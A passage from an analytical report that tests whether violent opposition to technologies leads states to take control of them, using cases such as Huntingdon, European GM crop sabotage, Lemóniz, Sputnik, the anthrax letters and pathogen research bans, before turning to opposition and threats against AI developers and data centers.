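The campaign made animal research less visible to the public. Universities stopped identifying their animal buildings and advised scientists not to discuss their work in public. When Oxford University resumed building an animal laboratory in 2005, after its first contractor had pulled out, it kept the names of the new builders secret. The institutions chose most of this secrecy themselves. The main legal restriction, a section of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 under which officials can be imprisoned for up to two years for disclosing confidential information, predated SHAC by 13 years.

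The backlash therefore reduced oversight without transferring control to the state, as the report earlier suggested could happen if AI companies shut out their critics. The reduction in oversight was also reversible. In 2012 a poll showed public support for animal research falling, and more than 40 organizations declared they would be more open. In May 2014, 72 of them signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, run by Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends the practice. Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, tell the media and the public more, give people chances to learn about the work, and report on their progress every year.

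The Concordat now has more than 120 signatories. According to its annual reports, nearly all of them explain their use of animals on their websites, and the ten institutions that carry out about half of the country's procedures publish their own figures. Many offer tours or films of their laboratories, but the institutions decide what to film, and opponents of animal testing regard much of this as public relations. The secrecy section of the 1986 Act is still in force.

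The 2009 convictions probably made openness easier by reducing the danger to staff. They can't be the whole explanation, because laboratories could have stayed hidden afterwards, and leading scientists argued that hiding had lost them public trust. Policing has not relaxed in the same way. In November 2025 the government proposed treating life sciences sites as "key national infrastructure", which would make interfering with their work a crime under a law made for roads, railways and power stations.

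### Destroyed crop trials

Opponents of GM crops had destroyed more than 100 field trials in Europe by 2010. Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist, counted only attacks on research by universities and public institutes. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) summarized an early version of his list, with more than 70 attacks in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, and his 2012 paper raised the total to about 80. Kuntz strongly supports the technology and nobody seems to have repeated his count independently, but most of the incidents were public and easy to confirm. Many of the trials were meant to test whether the crops were safe, so the attacks destroyed information that outsiders could have used to judge the crops.

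The authorities mostly treated the attacks as ordinary crime. Germany's agriculture minister called one series of attacks a "criminal conspiracy" and promised that prosecutors would act (Federal Ministry for Nutrition, Agriculture and Consumer Protection, *Federal Minister Seehofer condemns destruction of experimental field*, 2006). In 2008, France made destroying authorized GM crops a specific offense, with a heavier penalty for experimental crops.

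Some officials also wanted to keep the locations of trials secret to prevent sabotage. EU law requires governments to tell the public where GM plants are growing, and researchers complained that this helped vandals find them. The dispute reached the European Court of Justice after Pierre Azelvandre asked for the locations of trials in Sausheim, a town in Alsace, and the French authorities refused to give him all the details. In 2009 the judges ruled that a government could not keep a location secret on grounds of public order. The following year, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a public register of GM plots despite objections from the state of Saxony-Anhalt.

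Public research on GM crops then shrank in much of Europe. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* reported that applications in the EU had been falling since 2009. In France, according to Rice Today, field testing dropped to zero, many specialists moved to other subjects, and most of Europe's biotechnology companies relocated to the United States. Sabotage was only one cause. Most consumers did not want GM food, and several governments banned the crops. Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* reported that vandals in Germany wrecked university potato trials that were years away from commercial use. In 2009 the German government banned the only GM maize that farmers were growing there, but it did so under environmental law, and the ban was what opponents had asked for.

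### The guarded field at Reckenholz

Switzerland is the best place to look for centralization. Voters approved a moratorium on commercial GM crops in 2005, but research remained legal. In 2008, more than 30 activists threatened researchers at Reckenholz, on the edge of Zurich, and ruined most of a wheat trial. For every euro spent on the Swiss trials of those years, the scientists and the state spent about another 1.26 euros on security, biosafety and supervision. The national research program behind the trials concluded that money for guarding them should no longer come from research budgets.

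The government therefore paid for a permanent protected field, which opened in 2014. Agroscope, the federal agricultural research institute, runs the three-hectare site and puts its cost at 750,000 Swiss francs a year, including the original construction (Agroscope, 2019). Researchers have used it to test blight-resistant potatoes, apple trees that resist fire blight, a bacterial disease, and higher-yielding wheat from a German institute. Agroscope (2025) also lists more recent trials of gene-edited barley and wheat.

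This centralization is limited. Scientists still design the experiments, but a state institute, Agroscope, owns the field and is responsible for its security, and in practice almost all Swiss GM trials have moved there. Agroscope is civilian, the field's location is public, and the environment office must approve each trial and publishes the applications. Agroscope describes the site as the result of a broad political agreement to keep plant research free during the moratorium. Sabotage clearly led to the site's creation, but oversight is about as good as it was before.

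Other countries did not need to go this far. In 2012 scientists at Rothamsted, a research institute north of London, responded to a threat to destroy their GM wheat by making a video appeal and offering a public debate. The trial survived, but security cost roughly £2.2 million, while the experiment's own budget was about £730,000. The wheat was supposed to repel aphids but did not do so in the field, a result the scientists published in 2015.

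### Lemóniz

The nuclear plant at Lemóniz, near Bilbao, is the hardest case, because the builders abandoned it after a series of killings. Iberduero, a private electricity company, began the project in 1972 under the Franco dictatorship, before it had all the permits. *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (Serra Riera, 2026) describes the opposition as huge and mostly peaceful. Between 150,000 and 200,000 people marched through Bilbao in July 1977. Many of them saw the plant as something the dictatorship had forced on the Basques, and the protests became entangled with the wider conflict over Basque independence.

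ETA, the armed separatist group, joined in at the end of 1977. Its attacks on the plant killed three workers in 1978 and 1979. In early 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the plant be demolished within a week, and killed him when the deadline passed. NZPA-Reuter's *Power company bows to terrorist demand* reported that Iberduero suspended the work.

The state first responded by sharing control. Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* describes a March 1982 agreement under which a new Basque government company would manage the plant while Iberduero kept ownership. The Basque side obtained an audit of the construction, an emergency plan and some control over operations, but the central government refused its request for a referendum. On May 5, the day the new company's board took office, ETA killed the project director, Ángel Pascual. The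 Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* interpreted the killing as a declaration of war on the Basque government.

After the workers refused to return, officials and the company met and considered putting the area and the staff under military control, but rejected the idea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Basque workers on nuclear plant replaced with foreign technicians*. Iberduero wanted to close the plant and negotiate its sale to the state, but both governments thought nationalization would be a victory for terrorism. They chose to hire foreign technicians and improve security.

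Three months later the central government took over the management after all. *Real Decreto-ley 12/1982, de 27 de agosto* (Congreso de los Diputados, 1982) replaced Iberduero's directors, in everything concerning the plant, with a council made up of a president and up to five members chosen by the government, plus one member each from the owner and the management company. The council's only task was to finish and start the first reactor. The decree states that this was not a seizure, and Iberduero remained the owner. It cites the company's "serious difficulties" and the country's need for electricity, but does not mention ETA, attacks or public order.

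This is the only case in which violence led a state to take charge of the technology itself. The state centralized control under civilians, without classification or military command, but the Lemóniz plant was never finished. The Socialists won the October 1982 election after promising a moratorium on new nuclear plants, and Felipe González's government never resumed the project, according to Arozamena Ayala's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. In 1984 a revised national energy plan halted five unfinished reactors, including both at Lemóniz, and Spain cancelled them permanently in 1994.

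### Why Spain abandoned the plant

The economic historians de la Torre and Rubio-Varas argue in *¿España nuclearizada?* that the moratorium was mainly a financial rescue. Spain's electricity companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currency to build far more reactors than the country needed, and then interest rates and the dollar rose. By 1984, they were spending 75 of every 100 pesetas they billed on servicing their debts. González later gave safety and nuclear waste as his reasons, but the debts were real. The moratorium also stopped two reactors at Valdecaballeros, in western Spain, where ETA had no campaign, so reactors could be cancelled without being under attack.

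The timing suggests that ETA played a larger role. The government authorized the storage of nuclear fuel at Lemóniz at the end of 1980, and by May 1982 the first reactor was 96 percent complete. Almaraz, a plant with reactors of the same type, started up in 1981 and still operates. Without the killings, Lemóniz would probably have been running before the Socialists took office, and the moratorium spared reactors already in operation. The violence seems to explain why the plant was still unfinished in 1982, after which debt and the election result prevented its completion.

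Peaceful opposition mattered too, because it made the plant easy for the Socialists to give up. It had also defeated another Iberduero project, at Deba, farther along the coast, without help from ETA. Residents there collected signatures and held public talks, the town council published a critical report, and the provincial government came out against the plant in 1976. Serra Riera records that Iberduero then withdrew. Deba was much cheaper to cancel because the company had not started building there.

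ETA's campaign harmed the movement it claimed to support. Ryan's murder led to the first general strike against ETA, and some activists left the anti-nuclear committees. Those who remained complained in 1983 that the committees had lost their independence because of the armed struggle. The police banned marches after Pascual's death and broke up those that took place anyway. In 1979 a civil guard had shot dead a young protester, Gladys del Estal, at a demonstration in Navarre.

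### Research on violence and success

Reference works disagree about who stopped Lemóniz. The Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia says that violence stopped the plant where popular pressure had not. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Basque citizens end construction of Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant, 1976-1978* credits peaceful citizens, although construction continued until 1981. Anyone who compares violent and nonviolent movements statistically has to decide whom to credit in many cases like this.

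The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns achieved their goal 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to participation, since far more people will join a march than an armed group, and a large movement can win over soldiers and officials. Both rates have since fallen, and Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about a third of nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

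Critics mainly object that groups may turn to violence where the odds are already poor, which would make violence look less effective than it is, and that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalization in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. They studied unarmed crowds, so their finding is not evidence in favor of killing people. Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups that the US government listed as terrorist organizations and found in 2006 that they had achieved only 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. One of the groups was ETA. A study like this counts ETA's long fight for an independent state but could miss a lesser success, such as stopping a power plant.

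Other researchers study radical flanks, the more extreme groups within a broader movement. An extreme group might help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by association. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 nonviolent campaigns and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause made no consistent difference to success, but tended to reduce participation. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found a benefit in online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Those who read about a faction with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction. The experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people read a short text. Omar Wasow (2020) used voting records from the 1960s and estimated that violent protests moved white Americans toward the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential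 election.

None of this transfers easily to a campaign about a technology. Toppling a dictator ends his rule, but a company can move its laboratory abroad, as biotechnology firms did. Opponents of a power plant need a regulator, a court or a bank to block it, rather than soldiers to change sides. The experiments on animal rights and climate change are closer to the subject but deal only with public sympathy. These researchers also asked whether movements got what they wanted, while the backlash argument is about whether the state takes over the technology they oppose.

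### Policing the attackers

In these cases states mostly policed the attackers. The first two premises of the backlash argument held easily, because police and prosecutors treated the violence as their responsibility and legislatures gave them new powers with little resistance. The third premise, that the state's response extends to the technology, failed for Huntingdon and for most crop trials. It held in a weak form at Reckenholz and fully, for a few months, at Lemóniz. At both sites the state stepped in because private companies or researchers could no longer carry on alone. This differs from the mechanism in the LessWrong post, since officials had no wish to keep the technology from the public.

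Attacks in the United States on people who worked with computers and genetics fit the same pattern. Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against industrial technology. Officials would now class this as "anti-tech violent extremism". The FBI ran one of its longest investigations to find him, but nobody proposed to put computing under government control. In 1995, the year of his last attack, the government handed the internet's main network over to private companies.

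Governments had little reason to take over the animal-testing laboratories, potato trials or commercial nuclear plant, which had almost no military value, and ministers were content to leave them with their existing owners. AI has obvious military uses, so an attack on an AI laboratory could more easily become a pretext for a government to take control.

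## Shocks from outside: Sputnik and the anthrax letters

The main alternative to the backlash argument is that outside shocks bring a technology under security control, with or without domestic opposition. Two shocks to the United States are good tests of this explanation because neither followed a protest movement. The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit in October 1957, and letters containing anthrax spores reached journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001.

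### The alarm over Sputnik

Sputnik did little except transmit a radio signal, but a rocket able to put it into orbit could also carry a bomb to the United States. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, according to NASA, while the satellite the Americans were preparing weighed a little more than three. The physicist Edward Teller compared the setback to Pearl Harbor. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened six weeks of hearings in November.

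President Eisenhower was calmer than his critics, partly because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet bases since 1956, and the pictures gave him some reason to doubt that the United States was far behind. The flights were secret, so he couldn't use them to reassure anyone. On November 7 he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. According to NASA, members of Congress took this as a sign that he wanted civilians to have a large part in whatever came next.

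Eisenhower at first leaned toward leaving space to the Pentagon, which already had the rockets, because a second agency would duplicate its work. Killian and Vice President Richard Nixon argued against this. Scientists also pressed for a civilian agency, fearing that the armed forces would pay only for research that served military priorities. The Army, Navy and Air Force were competing for the new field, and Time reported in 1958 that the new law was partly meant to overcome this rivalry (Rothman, 2015).

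Another, secret reason was that spy satellites would have to pass over the Soviet Union, and nobody knew whether other countries would accept that as legal. In 1955 Eisenhower's National Security Council had approved a scientific satellite partly to establish that any satellite could cross borders freely. Sputnik then crossed dozens of borders without a formal protest, and a senior Pentagon official told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn. An open, scientific space program would help preserve that precedent.

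Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29, 1958. According to NASA, the new agency grew out of a small civilian body for aviation research, and the White House added rocket engineers from defense programs. The Act required NASA to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. It left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department, which had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency that February to run military space research, according to Space.com's *50 Years Ago*. The president would settle any dispute over whether a project belonged to NASA or the Defense Department.

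The military side of spaceflight stayed prominent. In December 1958 the Air Force used a missile to launch a satellite that broadcast a recording of Eisenhower wishing the world peace. According to the National Park Service, that type of missile could also have carried a thermonuclear warhead.

### The secret half of the space program

Eisenhower approved a spy satellite program, Corona, in February 1958, while his staff were still planning the civilian agency that became NASA. The CIA and the Air Force ran Corona together and told the public that its launches were part of a scientific and engineering program called Discoverer. After many failures, a Corona satellite returned film in August 1960. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

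In 1961 the US government set up the National Reconnaissance Office to manage its spy satellites. The government first officially admitted to photographing other countries from orbit in 1978, declassified the office's existence in 1992, and released the Corona satellite pictures in 1995.

NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office were both part of the US government and often used the same rockets, but outsiders could check NASA much more closely. When a fire killed three NASA astronauts in 1967, congressional committees questioned the agency's managers in public. The reconnaissance office answered only to a few cleared officials and legislators, and in 1994 even senators on the Intelligence Committee complained that it had not properly told them about a headquarters costing some $300 million. Secrecy also had uses. Corona's photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range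 missiles than many Americans feared, which helped calm the arms race, though most of the public did not see the evidence.

Sputnik supports the rival explanation only in part. This shock from abroad brought more money and urgency to military space work without any domestic opposition, but the Air Force had already asked for a reconnaissance satellite in 1955 and hired Lockheed to develop one in 1956. The United States would therefore probably have had secret satellites without Sputnik, though perhaps later. More surprisingly, this military shock led Congress to create NASA, an open civilian agency, at the height of the Cold War. The scientists who spoke up pushed for civilian control, much as their colleagues had in 1945.

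### The pledge against Star Wars

Scientists organized their largest protest over space against a program that was already military. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, much of it based in space, which the Pentagon called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and critics called Star Wars. The program began recruiting university researchers in the spring of 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Its officials described the academic response as overwhelming.

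Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois replied with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Its text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, calls the program "ill conceived and dangerous". The signers worried that taking part would lend their universities' prestige to dubious science and help the Pentagon win votes in Congress.

By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, one of the organizers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments, including almost 60 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. These are the organizers' own figures. In the departments that a British version reached, 545 of the 1,051 scientists signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British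 scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. Physics Today also reported that a rival American group that supported the program had about 90 members.

The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that neither supporters nor opponents expected the boycott to stop SDI, though critics hoped Congress would limit its funding. Every year Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but the program's budget still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988. Weapons companies and government laboratories did most of the research, so the Pentagon could manage without many of the professors.

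A technical study may have hurt the program more than the pledge did. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel with access to classified results concluded that it would take at least ten years of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work as missile defenses. President Clinton's defense secretary closed the SDI office in 1993 and replaced it with one that had more modest aims. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so it is hard to credit either the study or the pledge with much of the change. President Trump revived the idea of space-based defense in 2025 with his "Golden Dome" program.

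The Pentagon did threaten the critics. In 1986 its head of research, Donald Hicks, said he did not want to give money to scientists who openly rejected the department's aims. This pressure was on individuals, and the boycott did not lead the government to put other areas of physics under military control. The episode shows that thousands of experts can refuse to cooperate without provoking that response. Because SDI was military from the start, it can't show whether opposition would militarize a civilian technology.

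### The anthrax letters

The United States had begun to control dangerous microbes before 2001. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group obtained plague bacteria, and no law forbade him to have them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the National Security Council ordered a review of existing rules. Morse, a microbiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped lead the committee that proposed new ones. Congress included them in an antiterrorism law in April 1996. From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they sent or received any of 42 "select agents", microbes and toxins that could seriously threaten public health.

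The letters of 2001 caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain involved, the list it received was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its samples since before 1997 had never had to register. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason. The Act also barred certain people from handling select agents, including most convicted felons and citizens of countries the State Department had listed as sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register what they possessed and scientists to pass a security check by the attorney general.

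These rules count as a form of security control because they gave the police a part in deciding who could do one kind of civilian research. But the CDC and the Department of Agriculture still ran the system, and scientists remained free to publish their results. Most of the secrecy concerned which laboratory held which agent, since the 2002 law exempted those records from public disclosure. This helped protect the laboratories from thieves but made it harder for neighbors to learn what was nearby.

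After the anthrax letters, the government tightened its rules and spent far more on biodefense. Federal civilian biodefense spending rose from roughly $600 million in fiscal 2001 to about $4 billion in fiscal 2002. NIH spending on biodefense research rose from around $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by 2004. That year Congress also set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs. The government restricted access to select agents but paid many more laboratories to work with them, and by the end of 2012 it had approved more than 13,000 people to handle them.

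Investigators eventually traced the attack to the state's own program. In February 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, had sent the letters alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the allegation. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

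If the Justice Department was right, the attacker did not oppose the technology. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins feared for his anthrax vaccine program and hoped an attack would revive interest in it. Yet the first response to the letters focused on keeping microbes away from outsiders and foreigners considered suspicious. Rules on the danger from trusted insiders came later. The Pentagon tightened security at its laboratories after the investigation, and from 2012 the select agent rules required closer checks on people who worked with the most dangerous agents.

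Germany responded differently from the United States. Morse cites the biosecurity scholar Jonathan Tucker, who found that Germany treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. It kept using its existing safety laws, some of which went back to 1900. Germany had hoaxes in 2001 but no real anthrax attack, so the comparison does not show how it would have responded to one.

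### What the rules did to research

Scientists complained that the new rules would drive people out of the field. In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by counting research papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover. A rise in costs for all microbiologists should have affected *Klebsiella* papers too.

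| Research on | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola grew, but funding grew much faster, so each paper cost more. The cost of an anthrax paper rose to about 5.7 times its earlier level, while the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose to about 1.5 times. Relative to *Klebsiella*, an anthrax paper became about 3.7 times as expensive (calculated before rounding) and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* emphasized the drop in anthrax papers per dollar, which looks more dramatic without this comparison.

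The laws can't account for all of the rise in cost per paper. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in expensive high-security laboratories. Cost per paper would also rise for a while without new rules, because when a budget multiplies within two years, much of the money goes on buildings and training before it yields any papers. *Klebsiella* research had no such boom, so it is a poor control for this effect.

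The study is more useful on centralization. After 2002, more institutions took part in research on anthrax and Ebola, and military laboratories cooperated more with others, so the fear that a few approved laboratories would take over the field did not come true. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. Foreign cooperation grew on Ebola but shrank in part of the anthrax work. The researchers whom Dias and colleagues interviewed complained of paperwork and slow transfers of samples. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

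In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the select agent program lacked independence, The Scientist reported. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture inspected laboratories while also running some of their own.

### Flu experiments and the funding pause

The next dispute began among experts. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. Studies that give a microbe new abilities are known as gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped the experiments would help them recognize a dangerous strain in nature, while critics thought an accident could start a pandemic.

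In December 2011 a federal advisory board, set up after the anthrax letters, asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials looked for a way to share the full papers only with scientists who needed them, but American law had few options between open publication and classification. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government had meanwhile required its team to get an export license for the manuscript.

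Flu researchers voluntarily stopped these experiments from January 2012 to January 2013. New American rules followed in February 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The rules set out how funding agencies and universities should review risky projects, much as NIH rules had done for gene splicing after Asilomar. So the closest the government came to secrecy was a request to two journals, which it soon dropped.

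In 2014 several federal laboratories had accidents with dangerous microbes, and a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create a pandemic strain. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. A project could still go ahead if the NIH judged that it fell outside the definition of gain-of-function work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an internal committee passed one proposal in 2016 after an informal discussion. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but it based the account on government emails.

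The pause ended in December 2017, when a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services began to review the riskiest proposals. The department did not name the panel's members, and it approved two flu projects without announcing it. A journalist revealed the approvals in 2019. Although the department was civilian and none of this work was classified, outsiders could hardly judge what the department was doing.

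### After Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic drew the public into what had been a specialist argument. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but many Americans came to believe that it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American grants had paid for research on bat viruses. Congressional committees held angry hearings on the matter.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says that the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan experiments spurred the Biden administration's May 2024 policy. The policy required special review for more experiments, though fewer than officials had first proposed. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted one commentator disappointed that the public would not get details of the projects under review.

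Trump replaced this approach before it had really begun. In a May 2025 executive order, he told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or places with poor oversight and suspend the rest, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the government had suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

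The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), forbids federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including any that would make a microbe more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. A single new review body must judge any project that might fall into one of these categories before an agency can fund it. Universities that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern, but the White House will convene a group to monitor how AI affects biology.

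Security agencies have a secondary role. The director of national intelligence helps draw up the list, and intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies can give the review body information. Agencies can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if a project is critical to national security, and their annual reports go to the national security adviser, among others. But the bodies that already had the power to fund research, most of them civilian, keep it.

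The new rules are also more open than the 2017 rules in some respects. The review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, although it can omit information that might harm national security. In June 2025 the NIH began requiring universities' biosafety committees to publish their meeting minutes, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The NIH's director presented the July 2026 policy as fulfilling a promise to the public of "strong and transparent oversight" (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

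Many scientists think the ban is too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe laboratories rather than risk prohibiting research that prevents disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, said officials could interpret the wording too loosely or too strictly.

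The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies carry it out. They had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own committees. The suspended projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Privately funded experiments remain legal, since a general ban would need an act of Congress.

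Public anger after Covid-19 helped turn a system of review into a ban. The scientific arguments had changed little since 2014, and the 2024 policy, made while officials were still mainly listening to experts, relied on review. The ban came after an election, under a president who blamed the pandemic on a laboratory. This is the clearest case of public opposition leading the state to restrict a technology, but the state limited funding and did not make the research secret. The public would not have been as angry without the pandemic, so the effect of opposition can't be separated from the effect of the shock.

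### Would the state have taken control anyway?

The historical cases mostly count against the backlash argument's fourth premise, that the state would not have taken control without the opposition.

| Control | What prompted it | Did opposition cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy, 1942–1946 | War and rivalry, then a spy scandal | No |
| Permanent patent secrecy, 1951 | Wartime practice and the Cold War | No |
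| Spy satellites, from 1956 | Soviet secrecy and missiles | No |
| Armed guards for British plutonium, 1976 | Fear of theft and terrorism | No |
| State management of Lemóniz, 1982 | Killings, and a company in difficulty | Largely |
| American select agent rules, 1996–2002 | A plague scare and the anthrax letters | No |
| Guarded Swiss crop field, 2014 | Sabotage | Yes |
| American pathogen funding ban, 2025–2026 | A pandemic and public anger | Partly, but control is mainly civilian |

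The backlash argument held best at Lemóniz and the Swiss crop field, which were both single sites. It failed wherever the state classified a whole field of knowledge or put security officials in charge of access to it. The eight cases are a small, non-random sample, but they include the most famous examples of security control, which anyone making the argument would want to cite as support.

Outside shocks don't fully explain state control either, because a shock doesn't determine what kind of control follows. The United States created both a public agency and a secret one after Sputnik, and Congress chose licensing and background checks over classification after the anthrax letters. Officials usually turned to something they already had, such as the satellite the Air Force had ordered in 1956 or the 1997 list of microbes. Their earlier plans are therefore a better guide to the form of control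 than the shock is.

An attack by opponents of a technology would also be a shock, so the two explanations can overlap. The cases suggest that the state's response depends on what the attackers use. Congress restricted access to microbes after someone used one as a weapon in the anthrax letters. When campaigners used threats and violence against the laboratory Huntingdon Life Sciences, Parliament punished those tactics. The state has a direct reason to control a technology that someone has used to hurt people, but an attack on the technology's developers mainly gives it a reason to protect them.

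## How US agencies have treated opposition to AI

In December 2025, four months before the attack on Sam Altman's home, American police began to describe opposition to AI as a likely source of terrorism. Over the following year, federal officials, members of Congress and the president also treated some of AI's critics as a security problem. Meanwhile, lobbyists asked the government to protect AI as critical infrastructure, a status dams and nuclear plants already have.

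### Who opposes AI

About half of Americans are uneasy about AI, though most of them have never joined a campaign. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that 52 percent were worried about AI in September 2026.

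People who organize against AI mostly oppose data centers, usually because of electricity bills, water use or noise. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups in 24 states. It estimated that local opposition had helped to block or delay $64 billion in projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. These figures probably exaggerate the campaigners' effect, because delays often have several causes. But the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that voters have removed city council members over data center deals and that some localities have banned data centers. According to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026), candidates from both parties supported pauses on new data centers in the 2026 elections.

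The groups that fear human extinction are much smaller. PauseAI holds rallies and lobbies politicians, while Stop AI has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some opponents of AI object to a data center near their homes, while others think the next AI system may kill everyone. A county board can satisfy many of the neighbors by refusing a permit or making the company pay for new power lines, but it can do nothing about the danger the others see.

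### Attacks and threats

There are few recorded cases of violence by opponents of AI. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, a September 2025 analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on infrastructure such as data centers, but predicted more. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. The group said it remained committed to nonviolence.

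The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, found that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile online discussions. Its example of an actual attack was in Kathmandu, Nepal, where demonstrators protesting corruption, inequality and unemployment burned a data center that was not an AI facility.

Two incidents in April 2026 drew far more attention. On April 6 someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center in his district. Investigators reportedly found a note there that read "No Data Centers". The attack on Altman's home followed on April 10. The suspect, a 20-year-old Texan, had allegedly written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

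HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* reported that federal prosecutors were considering domestic terrorism charges in the Altman case. American law defines domestic terrorism but has no general crime of domestic terrorism, so the label mainly affects how officials investigate and how long a sentence they seek. No court had decided the allegations in either case when the Counter Extremism Project published *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, which cautioned that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. The incidents seem to have little in common, since one apparently grew out of a local planning dispute and the other out of fear for humanity as a whole.

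*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, October 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the attacks linked to opposition to AI so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. These attacks are minor compared with the destruction of crop trials in Europe or ETA's killings at Lemóniz.

### "Anti-tech extremism"

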